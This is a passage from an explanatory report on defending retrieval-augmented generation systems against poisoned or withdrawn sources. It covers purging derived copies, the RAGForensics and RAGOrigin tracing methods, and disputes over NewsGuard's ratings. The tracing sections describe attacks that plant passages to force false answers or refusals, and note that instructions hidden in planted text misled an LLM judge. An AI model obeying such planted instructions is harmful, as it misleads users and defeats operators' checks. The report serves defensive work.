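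A withdrawn source's status should include the reason for the withdrawal. A journal may retract a paper because its authors invented the data, or because the publisher printed it twice by mistake. Only the first reason casts doubt on the findings, and neither shows that the opposite claim is true. The operator must also verify who issued a retraction notice, because an attacker could easily use a forged one to remove a legitimate document.

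### Removing every copy

Deleting the original file leaves behind everything the system has made from it. The operator can find these copies only if it recorded where each came from.

| What remains | What the system must have recorded | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | The document each passage came from | Delete them |
| Embeddings | The passage each embedding represents | Delete them and confirm that searches no longer return them |
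| Graph relations and descriptions | Every document that contributed | Delete relations with no other support and rewrite merged descriptions from the remaining documents |
| Summaries and agents' stored notes | The passages used to write them | Write them again without the withdrawn passages |
| Cached answers | The passages in the prompt | Delete every answer that used a withdrawn passage |
| Reliability scores of other sources | The comparisons behind each score | Recalculate them without the withdrawn source |

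Merged graph descriptions are the hardest to clean if the system, like LightRAG in the building-regulations study, doesn't record their sources. The operator may then have to rebuild the graph. Reliability scores are easy to overlook. If the system scores sources by how well they agree with each other, the hijacker's claims will have raised the scores of sources that repeated them and lowered the scores of sources that contradicted them.

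If an operator collects withdrawal notices once a day, rebuilds its graph once a week and keeps cached answers for 24 hours, the delays add up, and a withdrawn claim can influence answers for up to nine days after the notice. The operator can test the removal by asking the affected questions again, first with the cache off and then with it on.

### Tracing a bad answer to its passages

Poisoned passages don't come with withdrawal notices, so the operator often knows only that a user has reported a wrong answer, and has to work out which passages caused it. Asking the model which passages it used is unreliable. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model missed 17% to 33% of the passages that the PoisonedRAG attack had planted.

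Their own system, RAGForensics, starts with the reported question and the wrong answer:

1. It retrieves the five passages closest to the question.
2. For each one, it asks a language model whether the passage tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. It removes the passages that the model flags and retrieves replacements.
4. It repeats these steps until it has five passages that the model considers harmless.

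Without the repetition, a planted passage in sixth place would move up and cause the same error again. Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks on three datasets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the honest ones. When they disguised the planted passages by adding the correct answer, RAGForensics missed at most 4.7%.

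*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from largely the same group, identifies a serious weakness in RAGForensics and proposes a replacement called RAGOrigin. RAGOrigin first ranks all passages by similarity to the question and divides them into groups of five. The language model then answers from each group in turn until at least half of the groups tried don't reproduce the wrong answer. If an attacker planted five passages and they rank highest, the first group reproduces the error and the second doesn't, so the search ends with ten candidates.

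RAGOrigin then gives each candidate passage u a responsibility score:

R(u) = [z(similarity) + z(relevance) + z(influence)] / 3.

Similarity compares the embeddings of the passage and the question. Relevance is how well a small language model predicts the words of the question after reading the passage, and influence is how well it predicts the wrong answer. The function z puts the three measures on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A clustering program splits the candidates into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

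The next table compares the systems on NQ. PoisonedRAG promotes a false answer, while the other four attacks were set up to make the system refuse to answer.

| Attack | Planted passages RAGForensics missed | Planted passages RAGOrigin missed | Attack success after RAGForensics | Attack success after RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 61% | 0% | 68% | 0% |
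| BadRAG | 79% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| Phantom | 79% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 80% | 0% | 93% | 0% |

Instructions hidden in the refusal attacks misled the language model that RAGForensics uses as a judge. RAGOrigin is less vulnerable because it measures probabilities instead of asking a model for a verdict. Across the five main datasets, it missed under 1% of planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean ones. It also worked when the researchers added ten relevant passages per question between the error and the investigation, as would happen in a growing corpus.

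Tracing took about two seconds on a machine with eight A800 processors and cost no more than $0.0004 per report. This is one of the few measured delays in this area, but it includes only computation time. The researchers generated the wrong answers themselves and passed them straight to the system, so the experiments don't show how long a planted passage would mislead people before someone reported it.

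Even a 3% error rate can do damage over time. If each search includes five honest passages, 1,000 reports could lead the operator to delete about 150 honest ones. Quarantining flagged passages until a person reviews them would be safer.

The larger danger is a false report. A company could report a correct but unflattering answer as wrong, and both systems would then search for the passages that support it. RAGForensics has its judge ignore whether the answer is true, and RAGOrigin's clustering always puts some passages in the higher-scoring group. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend human checks. They also suggest asking the model the question without any documents. If it still gives the reported answer, the operator can conclude that the documents weren't responsible. This test correctly identified 97% of errors that had nothing to do with poisoning, but it wouldn't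 protect a true answer that the model can give only with the documents.

Neither system can trace attacks that cause random wrong answers instead of a chosen one. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that tracing can become less accurate when attackers paraphrase the poison or when honest and malicious documents support each other. A trace also starts from one question. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 attack papers they surveyed cover attacks meant to affect many questions or records that the attacker can't list in advance, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such attacks. After finding one planted passage, an operator should therefore check everything else from the same account or upload.

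Removing a whole passage may also remove legitimate text around a planted sentence. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes RAGCharacter, which records the prompt behind each answer, then hides parts of the retrieved text and runs the prompt again to find the words that caused the answer. This would be useful for a long forum thread with one malicious comment.

A trace identifies the text behind an answer but doesn't show why someone wrote it. If a wrong answer came from last year's version of an agency's guideline, the operator should mark that version as superseded without recording it as an attack by the agency.

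### Who controls the ratings

Bought ratings save an operator much of this work but make its answers depend on another organisation's judgement. NewsGuard's ratings have been the subject of a political and legal dispute in the United States.

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded NewsGuard's records going back to the company's founding in 2018. WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026) reports that the FTC said it was investigating whether advertising boycotts broke antitrust law and had sent more than a dozen similar demands. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its opinions. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026) reports that the FTC withdrew the demand on 17 April, after NewsGuard had handed over more than 40,000 pages.

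A second dispute concerns the merger of two advertising companies, Omnicom and IPG. The FTC's draft conditions barred the merged company from steering advertising according to publishers' politics but didn't mention rating services. Newsmax's *Megamergers Omnicom, IPG Mum About NewsGuard Bias* (2025) presented this as a serious omission. By March 2026, according to WTOP News, the conditions also barred the company from using a service that rates news sites. NewsGuard says this has cost it business. The FTC argued on appeal that NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm from either the demand or the merger terms (Perlman, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*, 2026). Appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm on 6 October (Perlman, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, 2026).

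In a related case in August 2025, a judge blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the media, and found that the demand was probably retaliation for protected speech. The government replied that the demand was one of 17 and had nothing to do with the group's opinions, according to Nover's *Judge blocks FTC probe into liberal media watchdog*.

These cases are about what a government may do to a rating company, so they can't settle whether the ratings are fair. NewsGuard's critics include Newsmax, a conservative outlet that it gave 20 out of 100. Newsmax says the *Washington Post* has a perfect score despite what Newsmax regards as serious reporting failures. It also cites three studies by the Media Research Center, a conservative group, which found that liberal outlets scored significantly higher on average.

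NewsGuard replies that it applies published criteria to everyone and that some conservative outlets do better than liberal ones. Truthdig's opinion article *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* gives the examples of Fox News, which scored 69.5 against 49.5 for MS NOW, and the *National Review*, which scored 92.5 against 80 for CNN.

Neither argument is conclusive. A gap between the averages could come from biased raters or from real differences in how carefully the outlets work, and a few counterexamples don't explain the gap. A better test would check a random sample of factual claims from liberal and conservative outlets with the same rating. If the conservative outlets were more accurate, the ratings would be biased against them. Detecting a difference between 90% and 85% accuracy would take about 700 checked claims from each group, and liberals and conservatives would both have to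 accept the checkers.

Ratings in the six databases that were merged into the set of 11,520 domains generally correlated highly. This suggests that the ratings don't depend much on one company's quirks, but all six databases could share a bias. They can also rank outlets in a similar order and still disagree about which ones fall below a cutoff, which is what matters to an operator that blocks sources.

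Raters and the outlets they rate also have commercial interests. NewsGuard's customers include AI companies, so its audits of chatbots also advertise its product. Newsmax competes for advertising, which low ratings can drive away. An AI company that rates sources itself isn't neutral either if it owns some of them or pays them for content.

An operator can reduce its dependence on any one rater by using several and keeping a dated copy of every score. If a score changes suddenly, the operator can check whether the cause was new evidence, an error or political pressure before the change affects its system's answers.

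Publishers also need a way to appeal. NewsGuard asks a site for comment before failing it on any criterion, but an operator that turns the rating into a source prior makes a separate decision, which the publisher may never hear about. A fair process would show the publisher the evidence and have a different reviewer consider the reply. If the dispute is over a gradual loss of quality, the old score can stay in force until the appeal ends. If someone seems to have hijacked the site, the operator should suspend it as a source before hearing the appeal.

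Many publishers are never rated, so they have no rating to appeal. Professional raters mostly cover sites in English and a few western European languages, partly because an analyst has to be able to read the site. With the hand-set priors, an unrated Swahili newspaper classed as "unknown" gets 0.35, while an established English-language outlet gets 0.75. The Swahili report would need more than 2.14 times the English report's similarity score to rank above it, even for a question about local events in Tanzania.

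An operator could compare sources only with others in the same language. This would remove this penalty but leave the operator with little evidence of which Swahili sources are reliable. The operator could also use lists from press councils or national regulators, but where the government controls the regulator, such a list may favour state media and omit the independent outlets that contradict it.
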